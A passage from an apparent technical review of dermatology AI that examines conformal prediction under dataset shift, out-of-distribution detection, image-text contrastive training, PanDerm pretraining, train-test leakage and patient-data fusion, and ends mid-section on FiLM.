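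Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all patients, so coverage of a particular disease can still be poor. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the method on HAM10000. Overall coverage matched the guaranteed level, but coverage was above that level for moles and below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma. A clinic with a higher proportion of melanomas would then get lower overall coverage, even if each disease looked the same there as in HAM10000.

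In microscope images of lymph nodes, Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage fell below the guaranteed level on images from new hospitals, and also when they changed only the mix of diagnoses. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, ran a similar test on skin lesions. One of their networks was BiomedCLIP, which compares an image with written descriptions of the diagnoses. They set the conformal threshold on 2,050 HAM10000 images, aiming for 95% coverage, and applied it to other HAM10000 images and to 6,026 test images from ISIC 2019:

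| Diagnosis | Coverage on HAM10000 | Coverage on ISIC 2019 | ISIC 2019 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | 98.7% | 99.0% | 2,495 |
| Melanoma | 97.4% | 98.5% | 1,327 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 94.1% | 94.4% | 975 |
| Benign keratoses | 90.6% | 82.4% | 660 |
| Actinic keratosis | 60.0% | 21.1% | 374 |
| Vascular lesions | 87.5% | 76.0% | 104 |
| Dermatofibroma | 100% | 97.8% | 91 |

Overall, the prediction sets included the right diagnosis in 96% of cases on HAM10000 and, judging by the class figures, about 91% on ISIC 2019. Most of the drop was in actinic keratosis, where the sets omitted the right diagnosis in nearly four out of five cases. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because HAM10000 groups actinic keratosis with Bowen's disease and ISIC 2019 does not. Coverage did not drop similarly for melanoma. ISIC 2019's test images include some from the HAM10000 sources, so coverage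 might be lower on images from a completely new clinic.

Using a separate threshold for each diagnosis raised the coverage of actinic keratosis on ISIC 2019 to 96.5%, but the sets then contained an average of 5.9 of the seven diagnoses. Akhtar and Tanveer's own method uses more generous thresholds for diagnoses that did badly in validation and refuses unfamiliar images. These are its averages over four networks, next to those of a standard method:

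| Test images | Method | Coverage | Worst diagnosis | Diagnoses per set | Images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Standard | 92.7% | 44.0% | 5.95 of 7 | – |
| ISIC 2019 | Akhtar and Tanveer | 98.9% | 97.0% | 6.71 of 7 | 13.2% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Standard | 87.2% | 69.8% | 4.40 of 5 | – |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Akhtar and Tanveer | 99.9% | 98.9% | 4.99 of 5 | 32.1% |

The new method reached its target on the phone photographs of PAD-UFES-20 by listing almost every diagnosis. It ruled out at least one diagnosis in only 0.3% of cases. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge that adjusting thresholds cannot separate diseases that the network does not separate.

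These classifiers were weak. BiomedCLIP's first choice was right for 56.5% of HAM10000 images, whereas labelling every image a mole would be right for 67%. A network trained on HAM10000 should produce smaller prediction sets, but they may still be of little use. Mehrtens and colleagues' trained networks were 77.8% accurate, but when the team grouped the diagnoses as malignant or benign, most sets at high coverage contained both.

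### Detecting unfamiliar images and referring them

A classifier can also refer the patient to a doctor instead of classifying the lesion. The simplest rule refers every image whose highest score is below a cut-off. Other methods measure how far the classifier's internal features for an image are from those for the training images.

Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, tried an early version of this. They gave each of seven diagnoses its own yes-or-no output and threshold, and treated a lesion as unknown if every output was below its threshold. A single threshold would have rejected too many rare diseases, which tend to get lower scores. They left actinic keratosis out of training and included 439 images of it among 2,331 test images. The network classified 65.2% of the test images correctly, counting "unknown" as the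 right answer for actinic keratosis. When the test contained few unknown lesions, allowing the network to answer "unknown" lowered its accuracy, so the benefit depends on how often a clinic sees unfamiliar diseases.

Newer detectors still miss many unfamiliar diseases. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests one such detector on two skin datasets, ISIC-4 and Skin40. The AUC for telling new diseases from familiar ones was 0.857 on ISIC-4 and 0.733 on Skin40.

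If the paper's other measure is defined in the usual way, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would also accept 56% of the images of new diseases in ISIC-4 and 74% of those in Skin40. In a clinic with 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar cases, it would refer 45 familiar cases unnecessarily and accept 56 to 74 of the unfamiliar ones.

Detectors can also miss the image flaws that do the most harm. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks on ISIC images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on images with ink or charts. Most detectors worked better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to a skin lesion. Even with its best settings, no detector had an AUC above 0.75 for green, purple or black ink. Yet purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by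 9. Surgical markers are often violet, including the one that caused many false alarms in the 2018 experiment with marked moles.

Training a network to be less sensitive to the source of an image may stop such detectors from working. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) examined 13 networks trained to represent ISIC and PAD-UFES-20 images similarly. Distance-based detectors had an AUC of about 0.40, below chance, because they rated the PAD-UFES-20 phone photographs as more typical than held-out ISIC images. A simple classifier trained on the same features to tell the two sources apart reached 0.72 to 0.81, so the features still contained information about the source that the detectors missed.

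Akhtar and Tanveer's results show a similar problem in networks without this special training. They set their detector to reject about 5% of familiar images. On PAD-UFES-20, it rejected 83% of the photographs with BiomedCLIP but only 0.9% with OpenAI's CLIP. Yet a simple classifier could tell the two sources apart almost perfectly using either network's features. A clinic could train such a classifier on its own images without knowing any diagnoses. The classifier would show that the clinic's images differ from the training data, but not which diagnoses are wrong.

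Referring cases improves accuracy on the rest only if the classifier errs more often on the referred cases. In Attia and Mukherjee's test on 100 images of dark skin, referring the 37 unfamiliar ones would have removed two thirds of the balanced network's errors. It would also have left more than a third of these patients without an automated answer, which is a serious drawback where dermatologists are scarce.

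## Does training on images paired with text help?

Referring unfamiliar cases to a doctor limits the harm a weak network can do, but it doesn't make the network better at recognising them. Several groups have tried to improve recognition by training on skin images paired with written descriptions. Their models often beat older ones on collections from other sources. However, most of the newer models were also trained on more images and more diseases, and the gains were small in the study that comes closest to isolating the effect of text.

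### How contrastive training works

Most of these models use contrastive training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP. Developers collect pairs of an image and a text about it, such as a textbook figure and its caption. A network called the image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and another called the text encoder turns each text into a list of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

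The training software takes a batch of pairs and compares every image with every text. With three pairs, the similarities might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Melanoma text | Mole text | Psoriasis text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mole image | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Psoriasis image | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The correct matches are on the diagonal. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

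loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability that the network gives to the right text. The temperature, τ, controls how much small differences in similarity affect that probability. With τ = 0.1, the melanoma image gets a probability of only 0.27 for its own text, because the mole text is closer, and its loss is 1.32. The mole image gets 0.95 and a loss of 0.05, and the psoriasis image has almost no loss. The average of the three losses is 0.46. The software then does the same down the columns, matching each text to an image, and gets an average of 0.22. The total loss is the mean of the two averages, 0.34. Most of it comes from the melanoma image, so the next adjustment to the weights mainly moves that image closer to its own text and away from the mole text.

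Real batches contain thousands of pairs, and many of them show the same disease, but the loss still treats another patient's melanoma caption as a wrong answer for a melanoma image.

After training, the model can classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence for each diagnosis, such as "This is a skin image of melanoma", and the model picks the sentence that best matches the image. Developers can also discard the text encoder and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the image encoder's output. Neither method needs text about the patient.

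### Why text might help, and why it might not

Marini, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* that text helps because an image's appearance depends heavily on the device, whereas clinical notes use a fairly standard vocabulary. A dermoscopic image from Vienna and a phone photograph from Brazil may have few pixel patterns in common, but the notes for both can mention an irregular border and several colours. To match both images to their notes, the encoder has to find features that don't depend on the camera.

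But the loss rewards anything that helps match an image to its text, even if it is unrelated to the disease. If a textbook's photographs share a background and its captions share a writing style, a network can use one to predict the other. Some captions describe the source directly. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) captions SCIN's photographs using a template that includes the type of image and the skin tone as well as the diagnosis.

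The text can also just restate the label. A network trained on sentences like "This is a melanoma" learns from the same information as an ordinary classifier trained on the label "melanoma".

A model that can describe a disease in words may not recognise it in an image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) examines MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text. When asked, MedGemma described basal cell carcinoma in detail, but it never correctly diagnosed it from an image. Adding descriptions of the candidate diseases to the question improved its answers, and descriptions matched to the right diseases helped more than shuffled ones or general dermatology text.

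### A comparison with and without text

Marini, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Strategies for Synthesizing Clinical Notes for Medical Multimodal AI*, trained networks on the same images with and without text. They used 11,596 images with five diagnoses: moles, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, benign keratosis and actinic keratosis. The images came from BCN20000, the Turkish collection Derm12345, Derm7pt and the online atlas DermNet. They tested the networks internally on held-out images from these four sources and externally on six other collections.

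None of the images had real clinical notes, so the team made four kinds:

- **Template:** a fixed sentence that says whether the lesion is benign or malignant and names the diagnosis, with its subtype if known.
- **Fixed options:** GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, received the template sentence and chose from set lists of borders, colours and other features.
- **Free description:** GPT-4o-mini received the template sentence and described the lesion more freely.
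- **No diagnosis:** GPT-4o-mini had to describe and diagnose the lesion without the template sentence.

During training, the image and text encoders shared a classifier that learned to diagnose from the image and from the note. Extra losses, one of them contrastive, moved the embeddings of each image and its note closer together. At test time, the network needed only the image.

The team measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement:

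κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a classifier is right on 80% of images and would agree with the labels on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. The figures after "±" are standard deviations, presumably over repeated training runs:

| Test images | Image only | Template | Fixed options | Free description | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Internal* | | | | | |
| BCN20000 | 0.686 ± 0.018 | 0.712 ± 0.025 | 0.709 ± 0.018 | 0.711 ± 0.017 | 0.717 ± 0.011 |
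| Derm12345 | 0.719 ± 0.016 | 0.733 ± 0.018 | 0.735 ± 0.025 | 0.729 ± 0.022 | 0.736 ± 0.020 |
| Derm7pt | 0.586 ± 0.068 | 0.622 ± 0.052 | 0.624 ± 0.051 | 0.567 ± 0.045 | 0.588 ± 0.084 |
| DermNet | 0.725 ± 0.026 | 0.735 ± 0.044 | 0.712 ± 0.036 | 0.710 ± 0.034 | 0.736 ± 0.032 |
| *External* | | | | | |
| HAM10000 | 0.470 ± 0.014 | 0.479 ± 0.025 | 0.480 ± 0.023 | 0.482 ± 0.012 | 0.468 ± 0.029 |
| SKINL2 (Portugal) | 0.686 ± 0.094 | 0.738 ± 0.050 | 0.730 ± 0.049 | 0.743 ± 0.050 | 0.706 ± 0.056 |
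| Fitzpatrick17k | 0.418 ± 0.053 | 0.449 ± 0.046 | 0.436 ± 0.043 | 0.444 ± 0.045 | 0.456 ± 0.038 |
| Buenos Aires | 0.402 ± 0.064 | 0.413 ± 0.065 | 0.401 ± 0.075 | 0.441 ± 0.062 | 0.417 ± 0.059 |
| SD-198 | 0.518 ± 0.039 | 0.501 ± 0.037 | 0.486 ± 0.030 | 0.501 ± 0.036 | 0.547 ± 0.049 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 0.335 ± 0.053 | 0.384 ± 0.064 | 0.378 ± 0.051 | 0.369 ± 0.040 | 0.367 ± 0.048 |

Training with notes raised kappa in 19 of the 24 external comparisons, by an average of 0.014 to 0.025 depending on the kind of note. The largest gain was 0.057, on SKINL2, which is roughly eight more correctly classified images in a test set of only 198. That gain is smaller than the image-only network's standard deviation of 0.094.

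Three of the four kinds of note made the network worse on SD-198's user photographs. This contradicts the paper's summary, in which every network trained with notes matches or beats the image-only network on every dataset. Marini and colleagues point out that at least one kind of note helped on each external dataset. But if all five networks were equally good, at least one of the four trained with notes would still beat the image-only network by chance four times in five on any given dataset.

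The notes did little to close the performance gap between internal and external datasets. The image-only network's average kappa fell from 0.68 on the internal datasets to 0.47 on the external ones, a drop of 0.21. With template notes, both averages rose by about 0.02, so the drop stayed the same. Free descriptions reduced it to 0.18, the smallest drop of the four.

### Did the content of the notes matter?

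Three of the four kinds of note start from the diagnosis, and the template notes contain little else. The image-only network already had the diagnosis as its label, but template notes still improved the external results almost as much as free descriptions did (0.022 against 0.025 on average). The added detail about colours and borders therefore can't account for most of the gain.

GPT-4o-mini's notes were often wrong when it wasn't given the diagnosis. In their 2026 follow-up, Marini and colleagues found that these notes named the right diagnosis for 28% of BCN20000 images and 18% of Derm12345 images. The 2025 network trained on this kind of note still gained 0.022 on the external sets.

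Matching images to notes probably helps through regularisation, by keeping the network from fitting its training images too closely, whatever the notes contain. Marini and colleagues suggest this, though they also credit the medical knowledge in the text. Two comparisons could each help to separate these explanations: an image-only network with a similar extra task, and a network trained on notes shuffled among images of the same diagnosis.

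The 2025 results also give little support to the idea that text helps a model adapt to images from a different camera. With template notes, the similarity between images and their own notes was 0.70 to 0.80 on the internal datasets but only 0.29 on the phone photographs of PAD-UFES-20. The template's wording hadn't changed, so the image encoder must have failed to place many of the new photographs near the right words.

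The follow-up used about 16,000 training images, eight diagnoses and nine external test sets. Its image encoder, PanDerm, had already been trained on over two million skin images. Richer notes mattered more here. On zero-shot classification, the F1-score (weighted by class size) averaged 0.46 across the external sets with template notes and 0.58 with notes that DermLIP's captioning model wrote after receiving the diagnosis. Yet the template notes always included the right diagnosis, while DermLIP's sometimes didn't. When the same captioning model wrote notes without receiving the diagnosis, the average was 0.47, about the same as with the template.

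In the follow-up's main results, Marini and colleagues don't compare these networks with one trained on images alone, so the gain from 0.46 to 0.58 shows only that some notes are better than others. They compare them instead with MONET and DermLIP, which averaged 0.27 and 0.48 on the same nine sets. That comparison favours Marini's networks, which had trained on labels for exactly the eight diagnoses in the test. Removing the classifier that learned from those labels lowered their scores by 10 to 30 points.

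### MONET and DermLIP

MONET was trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical papers and textbooks. Its main purpose is to label visual features, such as ulcers. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, MONET does this better than supervised models trained on earlier annotated datasets.

Yan and colleagues built a larger dataset, Derm1M, from YouTube lectures, papers, medical forums, teaching materials and two public datasets. It has 1,029,761 pairs but only 403,563 images, since most images have more than one text. The texts cover 390 skin conditions. The team then trained several versions of DermLIP on it and tested them without any labelled examples. Daffodil is a set of five conditions that are not skin cancers, such as acne and vitiligo:

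| Zero-shot accuracy | HAM10000 | Fitzpatrick17k | PAD-UFES-20 | Daffodil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (general images) | 20.2% | 6.5% | 45.6% | 45.3% |
| BiomedCLIP (biomedical papers) | 63.5% | 9.6% | 45.1% | 58.2% |
| MONET | 29.7% | 14.0% | 44.3% | 72.2% |
| DermLIP, best version on average | 62.7% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 78.3% |

Calling every image in HAM10000 a mole would be right 67% of the time, so DermLIP's result there is less impressive than it looks. Its large improvement is on Fitzpatrick17k, where this test covers 113 conditions. MONET was also trained on paired text, so the use of text can't by itself explain DermLIP's lead over it. DermLIP had about four times as many training images and probably more examples of rare conditions. Its team also standardised the disease names in its captions using a list compiled partly from the labels of Fitzpatrick17k and HAM10000, which makes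 it easier to match an image to those labels.

The closest image-only comparison is with PanDerm-B, a version of PanDerm. The best version of DermLIP starts from PanDerm-B's weights and continues training on Derm1M's images and texts. The team fitted linear probes to both, using either 1% or all of the labelled training images in each collection. PanDerm-L is a larger image-only version:

| Linear probe accuracy | PanDerm-B, 1% | DermLIP, 1% | PanDerm-B, all | DermLIP, all | PanDerm-L, all |
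|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 70.3% | 75.5% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 9.3% | 15.8% | 46.3% | 57.0% | 58.4% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 47.1% | 56.6% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 75.9% |
| Daffodil | 73.6% | 84.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Average | 50.1% | 58.6% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

Training on Derm1M improved the average by 8.5 points when labels were scarce and by 4.6 points when all were available. This is useful for a clinic with few labelled images. But DermLIP had trained on 403,563 more images than PanDerm-B, so the improvement could come from the images, the texts or both. Separating the two would require continuing PanDerm-B's image-only training on the same images. With all the labels, PanDerm-L did slightly better than DermLIP, so a larger network trained on images alone can match it. MONET, whose image encoder is the same size as PanDerm-L's, averaged 75.3%, though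 it trained on far fewer images.

These probes also don't measure how much accuracy a finished classifier would lose when a clinic installed it, because each probe was trained and tested on the same collection and had already adapted to that collection's cameras and labels.

### Different text for the same images

In *MAKE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) kept Derm1M's images fixed and changed how training used the text. An ordinary CLIP model reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words) of a caption. MAKE instead splits the caption into sentences and adds two short texts, one about the disease and its broader category and one listing visual features. The loss counts all these texts as correct matches for the image. Another loss links single sentences to parts of the image, and sentences closer in meaning to the diagnosis get more weight.

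| Zero-shot accuracy | PAD-UFES-20 | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SD-128 | SNU-134 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONET | 43.1% | 23.0% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 13.3% | 22.9% |
| CLIP trained on Derm1M | 59.6% | 75.1% | 26.0% | 33.5% | 26.9% | 44.2% |
| With several texts per image | 60.6% | 80.9% | 32.1% | 35.3% | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Full MAKE | 59.5% | 82.7% | 32.4% | 39.1% | 32.7% | 49.3% |

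The last three rows use the same images, so the difference of 5.1 points between CLIP and MAKE must come from the text and the way the loss uses it. This is the best evidence that the content of the text can matter. The gain appears only on the four collections with many skin diseases. On PAD-UFES-20, which has six kinds of lesion, MAKE did no better than CLIP. Better text may therefore help mainly with telling many diseases apart, which is a different problem from recognising the same few lesions in images from a new camera. Zero-shot classification also depends on the text encoder, so some of the gain may come from better encoding of disease names rather than of images.

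### Textbook text and labels

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Skin*, collected nearly 10,000 pairs from 15 dermatology textbooks and used a language model to turn the captions into questions and answers. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images in words, on the textbook data, on 149,000 labelled images from public datasets, or on both. The resulting models, called SkinVL, then had to choose a diagnosis from a list:

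| Fine-tuning data | PAD-UFES-20 | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-Med) | 32.4% | 5.5% |
| Textbooks only | 15.0% | 3.5% |
| Labelled images only | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Both | 35.7% | 51.3% |
| For comparison: Qwen2.5-VL, a general model | 45.0% | 39.6% |

Training on textbook text alone made the model worse at diagnosis. Adding the text to labelled images raised accuracy on HAM10000 by 19 points, but the result is still below the 67% that a classifier would get by calling every lesion a mole. On PAD-UFES-20, a general model with no special dermatology training beat all three versions of SkinVL, even though the labelled data included training images from that collection.

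The team also fitted linear probes, and their accuracy changed very little. On DDI, it was 84.1% before fine-tuning and 82.6% after fine-tuning on both kinds of data. A small effect is expected, because the image encoder stayed frozen and fine-tuning changed only the layer that connects it to the language model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether text can improve an image encoder.

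### Are the external tests really external?

Zeng and colleagues' labelled training images include ISIC 2019, which contains HAM10000, yet they describe HAM10000 as unseen during training. Unless they removed the shared images, the 51.3% score comes partly from images the model was trained on.

The problem is harder to detect for models trained on material from the internet, because lecturers, forum users and textbook authors can reuse pictures from the public atlases behind Fitzpatrick17k. Yan and colleagues call their test collections external but describe no search for copies of the test images in Derm1M. *MAKE* describes no such search either. Comparing Derm1M's 403,563 images with Fitzpatrick17k's 16,577 would take about 6.7 billion similarity scores, which a single modern graphics card could easily compute.

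Test images that also appear in the training data help a model trained with text more than one trained on images alone, because the caption often gives the diagnosis. Such copies would therefore inflate DermLIP's lead over PanDerm-B, which seems to show the value of text. On Fitzpatrick17k, copies could explain the whole 10.7-point lead if they made up about a fifth of the test images and DermLIP classified all of them correctly. The smaller gains on HAM10000 and PAD-UFES-20 are more trustworthy, because those images come from clinics and are less likely to appear in lectures.

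DermNet's results in *MAKE* look suspicious too. Replacing MONET with a CLIP model trained on Derm1M raised accuracy by 52 points on DermNet, but by only 12 to 16 points on each of the other four collections. DermNet is a public website, so its pictures could easily have ended up in Derm1M. Copies would have to make up around 60% of the test images to explain the whole difference. Marini and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller lead for DermLIP over MONET on 140 DermNet images of common lesions, with F1-scores of 0.49 and 0.39. Settling the question would require a search for copies.

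DermLIP's training set, Derm1M, includes 6,518 pairs from SCIN with the diagnoses in the captions, so SCIN was not an external dataset for DermLIP when Kunwor and colleagues tested it there. MONET did almost as well, though, and SCIN is not among its listed training sources. Derm1M also includes 10,619 pairs from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and one of the nine external sets in the 2026 study of synthetic notes comes from the same hospital. DermLIP's score on that set may therefore be too high.

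Training and test data also overlap in other medical fields. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) warns that some public versions of CXR-CLIP, a chest X-ray model, were trained on the CheXpert collection, so a zero-shot score on CheXpert counts as a test on new data only if the exact version is known not to have trained on it. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) checked microscope images for overlap by patient and by hospital. Either kind of overlap left traces in the models' features and measurably raised the accuracy of a published model. A search for copied skin photographs would therefore miss some of the overlap, because a different picture of the same patient, or of another patient at the same clinic, can also give a model an advantage.

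## Does training on several kinds of image, or adding patient data, help?

PanDerm, a network pretrained on four kinds of skin image, outperformed other models on images from other hospitals, but no experiment shows that the variety of images was the reason. Adding patient data, such as age and body site, has raised accuracy on HAM10000. There is less evidence from new datasets, and it is less favourable. In a test on 1,117 difficult cases, PanDerm did worse when it was given photographs and patient data along with the dermoscopic image.

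Researchers call both approaches multimodal, but they differ in what a clinic must supply for each diagnosis. A network pretrained on several kinds of image can still make a diagnosis from one picture, while a network built to use patient data needs the same kinds of information about every new patient.

### How PanDerm learns from unlabelled images

PanDerm's developers pretrained it on about 2.1 million images from 11 sources, without using any diagnoses. About 35% of the images are lesions cropped from total body photographs, which 92 cameras take at once. Another 25% are microscope images of biopsied tissue, 21% are clinical photographs and 18% are dermoscopic images. More than half of the collection comes from Australia and New Zealand.

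*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes the training task, which is to fill in the missing parts of an image:

1. The software cuts an image into small square patches and hides half of them.
2. PanDerm's image encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers.
3. A second network, the regressor, uses these lists to predict a list for each hidden patch.
4. OpenAI's CLIP, acting as a teacher, processes the whole image and produces its own list for every patch.
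5. The loss measures how far the lists from the encoder and the regressor are from CLIP's, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The network has to use the colours and borders in the visible part of a mole to predict the hidden part, so it can learn about skin from unlabelled images. After pretraining, the developers keep only the encoder and fit a classifier to its output.

CLIP was trained on images paired with text, so text plays an indirect part in PanDerm. On eight skin datasets, the average score (apparently an AUC) was 94.6% with a large general-purpose CLIP as the teacher, 92.7% for the base model without it, and 91.9% with BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, as the teacher. The PanDerm team thinks the medical versions had trained on too few skin images.

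### PanDerm on images from other hospitals

The team tested how well PanDerm and three other pretrained networks diagnosed melanoma in images from seven outside medical centres. One of the other networks had trained on labelled everyday photographs from ImageNet, DINOv2 on everyday images without labels, and SwAVDerm on skin images found through search engines. PanDerm had the highest AUC on all seven datasets, with leads of 4.0, 2.6 and 2.1 points on three sets of clinical photographs.

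A network can score higher than others on new images and still have lost more accuracy than they did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PanDerm's AUC fell from 0.95 on images from the same source as its training data to 0.74 on images from elsewhere, while another network's fell from 0.90 to 0.70. PanDerm would lead by 0.04 on the new images but would have lost 0.21, compared with the other network's 0.20. Calculating the real losses would require the same melanoma classifiers' scores on images from the source of their training data, but the paper does not say which images they trained on.

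The paper does give exact AUCs for another comparison, in which the team fitted a linear probe on part of each collection and tested it on the rest:

| Collection | Type of image | ImageNet network | DINOv2 | SwAVDerm | PanDerm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Dermoscopic | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| BCN20000 | Dermoscopic | 0.914 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 0.952 |
| Buenos Aires | Dermoscopic | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.854 | 0.948 |
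| New York | Dermoscopic | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.720 | 0.761 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | Photographs | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.865 | 0.935 |
| Derm7pt | Photographs | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.768 | 0.876 |
| DDI | Photographs | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.843 |

PanDerm beat the next-best network by an average of about 3 points on the dermoscopic collections and 7 on the photographs. Like DermLIP's probe results, these measure how useful the features are to a clinic with its own labelled images, but not how well a finished classifier would work there.

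PanDerm's features can greatly reduce the number of images a clinic has to label. With 30% of the labelled images in PAD-UFES-20, its AUC was 0.910, higher than any other network's AUC with all of the labelled images. But on the Derm7pt photographs, PanDerm clearly beat DINOv2 only with all the labels.

### Variety or scale?

PanDerm differs from the models it was compared with in the number and kinds of skin images used for training, the training method and the teacher model. Any of these differences could explain its better results.

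The amount of data probably matters, because performance rose as the pretraining set grew from 0.8 to 1.8 million images. The method matters too, because when DINOv2 and two other networks continued pretraining on the same skin images, PanDerm reached its best performance after 200 passes through the data, while the leading alternatives needed 500 to 800. Training on skin images is not enough by itself, since SwAVDerm had the lowest AUC on five of the seven collections in the table, behind two networks trained on everyday images.

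No comparison in the paper changes the kinds of image while keeping the total number of images fixed. The team could have done this by pretraining one network on its 384,441 dermoscopic images and another on the same number of images split evenly among the four kinds. Testing both on dermoscopic images and photographs from new hospitals would show what variety adds. Pretraining on photographs probably helps with photographs, as PanDerm's larger leads on them suggest. It is less clear how half a million microscope images would help with phone photographs.

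PanDerm's pretraining also doesn't use the pairing in its largest data source, which consists mostly of pairs of a dermoscopic image and a clinical photograph of the same lesion. The training task handles each image separately, so the loss doesn't reward the network for representing the two pictures similarly. Adding such a reward is the most obvious way to make the network less sensitive to the camera.

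Using several kinds of image doesn't guarantee a variety of patients either. In the three Australian studies that supplied total body and dermoscopic images, nearly all the participants had fair or medium skin, and none had skin darker than olive. PanDerm nevertheless did no worse on dark skin than on light skin in DDI. It correctly classified 75% of the test images of skin types I–II and 84% of those of types V–VI. With about 40 images in each group, either figure could be off by more than 10 points.

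PanDerm, which was pretrained on two million images and then fine-tuned on HAM10000, scored a balanced accuracy of 0.804 on the official ISIC 2018 test images, even though these came mostly from sources represented in its training data. The winner of the 2018 challenge had scored 0.885 on essentially the same images. The comparison is a little unfair to PanDerm, because challenge teams often combine many networks and the winner was the best of many entries, but a large pretraining set clearly does not outweigh every other factor.

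### Photographs and patient data in a realistic test

MIDAS and MILK10k pair dermoscopic images with photographs, so researchers could use them to compare networks trained on one kind of image with a network trained on both. A network that needs both images to make a diagnosis carries an extra risk, because a new clinic may take either of them differently.

Anriot and colleagues' comparison of AI with physicians seems to have run into this problem. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes its design. The 1,117 cases each had a photograph, a dermoscopic image, the patient's demographics and the history of the lesion. The team deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. They tested 652 physicians, an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm on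 choosing among nine diagnostic categories:

| Reader or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with less than 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with more than 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image, photograph and patient data | 66.3% |

The extra inputs lowered PanDerm's score by 5.9 points, or about 66 cases, which is too many to be due to chance. Both versions diagnosed the same cases, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop.

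Anriot and colleagues think a change in the photographs is the likely cause. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the model was trained on close-up photographs, whereas the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more of the surroundings. This explanation is plausible, but the team added the photographs and the patient data together, so the patient data could also have contributed. Testing PanDerm with each separately would show whether it did.

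With the extra inputs, the classifier also raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers. On the simpler task of deciding whether a lesion was malignant, the dermoscopic version had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and a specificity of 94%, which together imply a sensitivity of about 70%. The version with all the inputs had a specificity of 97% but a lower balanced accuracy, which puts its sensitivity below about 68%, so it missed more than three in ten cancers. Many of the cancers that both versions missed were on the palms, soles or nails. Anriot and colleagues suggest that public training collections contain too few melanomas from these sites.

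The dermoscopic version had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' combined assessment. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more cancers but reduced its very high specificity. The most experienced physicians still had the highest sensitivity of any group at the thresholds used.

Most of the patients in the study were of European origin, and the results may not hold for people with darker skin.

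### How a network combines an image with patient data

Developers must convert patient data into numbers before a network can use it. They typically scale age to between 0 and 1, and represent sex and body site each as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the right category. They can then combine these numbers with the image in several ways.

**Concatenation** joins the list of numbers from the image to the list from the patient data, and a classifier uses the combined list. If that classifier is a single linear layer, the score for a diagnosis is

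score = w · z(image) + v · z(patient)

where z(image) and z(patient) are the two lists, and w and v are weights that the network learns. Being 70 years old then adds the same amount to the melanoma score whatever the lesion looks like. A classifier with more layers can learn that age matters more for some lesions than for others.

**Attention** lets the patient data influence which parts of the image count. The network turns the patient data into a list q and each region j of the image into a list k(j), then gives the region the weight

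a(j) = exp(q · k(j)) / Σᵢ exp(q · k(i))

The weights add up to one, and the network uses them to average the regions' features. For example, if the lesion is on the sole of the foot, the network could learn to give more weight to regions where pigment follows the ridges of the skin.

**Feature-wise linear modulation**, or FiLM, uses the patient data to rescale the image features. For each feature h(c), a small network calculates a multiplier γ(c) and an offset β(c) from the patient data m:

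new h(c) = γ(c, m) × h(c) + β(c, m)

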